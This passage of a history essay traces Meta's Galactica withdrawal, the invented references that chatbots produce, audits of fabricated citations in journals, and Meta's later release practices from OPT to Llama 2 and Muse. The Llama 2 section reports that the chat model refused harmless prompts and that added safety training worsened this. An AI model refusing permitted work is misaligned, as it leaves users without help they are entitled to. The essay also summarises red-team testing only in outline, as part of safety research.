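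ChatGPT and Galactica failed in similar ways. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic in 2023, it made up all five titles and gave identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. When they asked again, it gave the same titles with different years. Algaba and colleagues later had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, generate 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40 to 50 percent of the references existed, and about nine in ten of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Galactica also did well on famous papers and made up obscure ones.

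These results show that anyone who thought invented references were reason enough to close Galactica had a similar reason to object to ChatGPT, but they do not show that critics held Galactica to a stricter standard for the same error rate.

### How the episode entered the record

Two months after the withdrawal, Carpenter called Galactica "woefully biased and uninformed". By the first anniversary, the tone had softened. VentureBeat presented the episode as an early public encounter with hallucination, before the word was mainstream. Pineau thought such errors would hardly have been news by the anniversary. She added that people still asked her for the model, although anyone could download it.

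The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports about harm from AI, classes the withdrawal as an incident, the category for harm that has already happened, rather than a hazard. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* refers to harm to communities through inaccurate and biased scientific information. This overstates the evidence, because most of the outputs that reached the press came from people who were testing the demo and knew that the text was false. "Hazard" would arguably have been the better label for a demo that lasted two days.

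### What happened to scientific references

Researchers can now check Michael Black's prediction that fabricated science would slip into the literature, because they can look up a cited reference to see whether it exists.

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, began one such audit after a near miss. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing about hallucination, had checked all the references. A journal editor still queried one, which turned out not to exist, Topaz told Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, an interview in Chinese. This weakens LeCun's comparison with driving assistance, which relied on a competent author catching the mistakes, because Topaz was competent and checked the references but still missed the fake one.

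Topaz's team examined about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and verified some 97 million references with a standard identifier. A language model helped separate fabrications from typing errors and shortened titles, and independent reviewers then checked the results. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91 percent. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

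The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In the worst case that Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked in a cancer journal article were fabricated and listed real specialists as authors. At the time of the team's audit, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

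The audit did not establish the cause. Paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct are also possible explanations, as Practical Neurology notes. Topaz pointed to the timing, since the rise became steep in mid-2024 and biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But 200 days after ChatGPT's launch was only June 2023, so the publication delay is consistent with a steep rise in mid-2024 only if researchers took up chatbots gradually.

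*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) offers better evidence that AI is responsible. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Invented references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. They also gave extra credit to already prominent scholars. Yin's conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 invented references, far more than Topaz's team found in three years. Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. Topaz's team skipped references without an identifier and did not measure how many fabrications it missed, while Yin's figure is an estimate for a wider range of papers.

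Language researchers have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed invented references at the main American conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, though they were still rare.

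Black was therefore right about how the harm would happen. The harm has been smaller than his phrase "deep scientific fakes" suggests, since even at the 2026 rate more than 99 percent of the biomedical papers had no confirmed fabrication. LeCun's reply that such harm had not occurred was fair in 2022 but is no longer true. Withdrawing the Galactica demo cannot have done much to prevent this, because researchers soon had far more popular chatbots to write with.

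Newer models still invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on identical prompts and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini and a smaller GPT-5 model also gave far fewer references than the others, so their lower rates may come partly from leaving out doubtful ones. Web access, which the Galactica team had recommended as a future improvement, helps a model find real papers, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found invented references even in systems that could search.

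### What the defenders got right

Galactica's defenders also predicted that language models would be useful to science, and they were right about the basic habit of asking a model for answers. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said that people with a question now ask an AI assistant and no longer go to a primary source. That is close to the replacement for search that Galactica's developers had in mind. LeCun had left Meta by then, and he still thought that warnings about the dangers of AI were greatly overstated.

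His claims for the technology had become modest. He called language models good at storing and repeating knowledge, and said they could "invent new things a little bit" only in mathematics and coding. By the end of 2026, that description understated their mathematical ability, since AI systems had solved famous open problems and computers had checked the proofs step by step.

LeCun singled out those two fields because a computer can automatically test whether a new theorem or program is correct, so a false start does little harm. No program can check all the claims in the encyclopedia articles and literature reviews that Galactica wrote. Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier, and Topaz's team has asked journals to do it automatically for every submitted manuscript.

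## What Meta changed in its later releases

Three months after it took down the Galactica demo, Meta released its next major language model, Llama, but only to researchers who applied for it. LeCun said Meta limited access because of the reaction to Galactica. But Meta had restricted its largest models in much the same way before Galactica.

### Meta's practice before Galactica

Meta announced OPT-175B, a general-purpose language model about the size of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the company would give the weights to people at academic, government and civil society organisations, and to industrial research laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, which had up to 30 billion parameters at launch.

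For OPT-175B, Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to their earlier publications, had a university or laboratory email address and described their research plans in detail. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link. By late July, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities (Meta, 2022).

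In August 2022 Meta used OPT-175B to build a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which could search the internet. Anyone could download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, the project's technical page, but people had to apply for the 175-billion version. Meta also opened a public demo. According to Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to be adults in the United States, acknowledge that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose.

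Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the chatbot became offensive almost as soon as it was available. According to The New York Times (2023), it also told people that Donald Trump was still president and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "creepy". Joelle Pineau defended the demo at the time, calling some of the replies painful to see but writing that public demos "are important for building truly robust conversational AI systems". A quarter of participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 messages, and had flagged 0.11 percent of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate.

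Three months before Galactica, Meta had met a similar outcry over BlenderBot and stood by its demo. BlenderBot's errors were easier to defend because Meta offered it for research and entertainment, and people were unlikely to cite it in a paper. Galactica's release was more unusual in that Meta let anyone download the weights of the largest version, which it had not done with OPT or BlenderBot.

### The first Llama

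Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023 as four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It did not open a public demo. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta directed people to an application form and said it would decide on access case by case.

Llama was no safer than Galactica. Like Galactica, it was a base model, and Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* warns that it could produce offensive content and incorrect information because it had not been trained on human feedback. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) concluded from the model's TruthfulQA results that it was "likely to hallucinate incorrect answers". On CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes, the largest Llama preferred the more stereotyped sentence 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for Galactica.

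Meta made much more modest claims for Llama, however. It presented the model as something for researchers to study, including its tendency to hallucinate, and did not promise relevant references. Scientific papers supplied only 2.5 percent of the training data, and Touvron and colleagues had removed the bibliographies. They were following an earlier project's method, so the removal was probably not a response to Galactica.

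When someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, referring to Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would "destroy the fabric of society". VentureBeat quoted the exchange in its anniversary article.

When LeCun shared the Llama paper, he also wrote that Meta was releasing all the models to the research community "under a GPL v3 license". That open-source licence, which permits commercial use, applied only to the code for running Llama. The weights came under Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which permits only non-commercial research, rules out military and surveillance uses, and allows Meta to terminate the agreement at any time by giving notice. Galactica's weights had also come with a ban on commercial use, so the main new restriction was that people had to apply for access.

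It held for about a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in early March. People began running Llama on their own machines. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies but said it would keep its release strategy, which it thought balanced responsibility and openness.

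Others criticised Meta despite the form. The New York Times reported that researchers at Stanford University had shown that Llama could easily generate racist material. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's approach was risky and open to abuse, and compared it unfavourably with OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT.

### Pineau's lessons and Llama 2

In November 2023 Pineau told VentureBeat that the lessons from Galactica had gone into Meta's next generation of models. She cited the gap between public expectations and the state of the research, and said Meta had released Galactica without a responsible use guide but had since learned to provide one. She added, "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release."

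Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 with a *Responsible Use Guide* (2023). The guide advises developers to decide what content their product should allow, train the model further for that purpose, test it with hostile prompts, filter inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. Meta had published the first Llama with a paper and a model card but no such guide, so it did not act on this lesson until eight months after it withdrew the Galactica demo, when it had already released another major model.

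The guide is for people who build products, so it would have done little for visitors to the Galactica demo. The change in training mattered more for ordinary users. Meta released Llama 2 both as base models and as chat models, called Llama 2-Chat, which it had trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies.

The technical paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes the model's safety training. Meta used human feedback, as OpenAI had for ChatGPT, with a separate reward model for safety. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out an unsafe reply and picked the safest of several answers. Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts and collected the replies. It kept only the replies that the reward model scored higher than those given without the instruction, then trained the model to produce them without it.

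More than 350 people also tried to get bad replies from the models before the release. Meta measured progress by the number of successful prompts each tester wrote per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model over several rounds. Some testers checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta described the findings as marginal and said it had dealt with them. Dan Hendrycks had asked for this kind of testing after the Galactica launch.

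Meta also measured how often the chat model refused harmless requests, which had been Willie Agnew's complaint about Galactica's blocked words. The developers wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and a far higher share of these prompts. More safety training made the problem worse, and Meta had not solved it.

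When Meta tested its largest model, the training had cut the share of toxic replies on one benchmark from 24.6 percent to 0.01 percent. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50 to 64 percent, though ChatGPT scored 78 percent. Neither test counts invented references, the fault scientists complained about most in Galactica, so the results don't show whether Meta had reduced it.

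Pineau's remark about managing the release is harder to check because she did not say what it would involve. If she meant limiting access to selected testers, as Andrew Ng had suggested for Galactica, Meta did the opposite with Llama 2. It made the model free for research and commercial use and offered it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services (Meta, 2023). People who wanted the weights from Hugging Face had to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence, but they no longer had to be researchers. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits illegal and harmful uses, but it cannot prevent misuse by someone who has the weights.

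Meta also continued to release base models. It had deliberately left toxic text in their training data, partly so that developers could use the models to detect hate speech, and it told developers to do significant safety training before putting them into a product. Ross Taylor regretted opening a demo of Galactica, a base model, "without checks". Meta's practice had changed in that narrower respect, because it now did the checks and had a trained chat model to offer.

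### How much of this was due to Galactica

LeCun's answer about the form is direct testimony from Meta's chief AI scientist, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta had used nearly the same arrangement for OPT-175B six months before Galactica. In announcing both OPT-175B and Llama, Meta justified the non-commercial licence with the words "To maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and listed the same groups of eligible applicants. After the leak, a Meta spokesperson told Vice that the company had shared Llama in a way "consistent with how we have shared previous large language models", which was true of OPT-175B but not of Galactica.

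| Release | Public demo | Largest model's weights | Smaller models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | None announced | By application | Open to anyone |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Adults in the United States | By application | Open to anyone |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Anyone, from 15 to 17 November | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Llama, February 2023 | None | By application | By application |
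| Llama 2, July 2023 | None announced | Contact details and licence | Contact details and licence |

Meta had let anyone download the small OPT models, but people had to apply even for the smallest Llama. Galactica's reception could explain this difference, but Meta also had a reason unrelated to Galactica, because the small Llama models were much more capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 35.1 percent, while an OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 26.1 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Touvron and colleagues also reported that the 13-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics chip.

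The New York Times has the best account of the discussions inside Meta, based largely on unnamed people familiar with them. About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, LeCun told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. LeCun had long argued that open release would attract outside developers who could help Meta improve its models faster. His researchers in Paris had almost finished a model, then called Genesis, and wanted to release it openly.

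Meta's legal and policy teams objected to an open release. They reminded Zuckerberg of the anger over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and of the scrutiny from Congress and the press after the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could attract regulators already watching the company. Zuckerberg wanted to move quickly, and in late January he reorganised parts of Meta around AI. The company renamed its Genesis model Llama and released it to about 4,000 outside researchers.

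Judging by the order of events, the application form looks like a compromise between researchers who wanted an open release and lawyers who feared one. None of the objections in the newspaper's account concerns Galactica, but the episode may have strengthened them because it had just shown how quickly people would blame Meta for a model's output. Taylor also attributed Galactica's hostile reception to Meta's reputation after 2016.

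Meta did not mention Galactica in its announcement of Llama, in the model card or in the main text of the paper, although Touvron and colleagues discussed OPT there. It did not mention Galactica in the Llama 2 announcement either, and the letter that opens the *Responsible Use Guide* lists only OPT-175B and the first Llama as earlier language models. These omissions are weak evidence against LeCun's account, because companies rarely mention an embarrassment when they launch a product. But without any mention in these documents, the link between Galactica and Llama depends on what he and Pineau said about it.

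The Galactica withdrawal explains even less about the wider release of Llama 2. Meta opened this stronger model to businesses five months after the first Llama, which it probably would not have done if fear of another outcry had driven its decisions. Competition with ChatGPT is a better explanation, since Meta was behind and LeCun had argued that openness would help it catch up. The partnership with Microsoft gave Meta a commercial route to customers.

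The leak probably mattered too, because it had already put the first Llama beyond Meta's control, so a strict application process for its successor would have protected less. Checking each request by hand would also have been slow, since Meta had received more than 100,000 for the first Llama, over twenty times the number for OPT-175B in its first three months. Meta itself gave a different reason, arguing that open release was safer because many outside developers could find and fix faults. This is close to LeCun's case for putting Galactica online.

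### From Llama to Muse

By April 2024 Meta again had a public website with a text box, this time for an assistant built on Llama 3 and also called Meta AI. It kept releasing Llama weights until April 2025, when it published two Llama 4 models. It also announced a much larger one, Behemoth, but never released it. Zuckerberg was reportedly unhappy with Llama 4, and in June 2025 he set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI.

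Most of the people and institutions behind Galactica's launch later left Meta or shut down. Papers with Code closed its website in July 2025. LeCun left Meta on 20 November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, on 8 April 2026. Meta's assistant runs on it, and outside developers can use it through Meta's servers, but Meta did not release the weights at launch. In August the company released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Its Apache licence permits commercial use.

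This resembles Meta's policy of May 2022, when it gave away its small models and restricted the largest, OPT-175B. In that case, though, approved researchers could still study the weights on their own machines. Galactica is unlikely to be why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, because Meta released the weights of increasingly capable models for almost two years after Llama 2.
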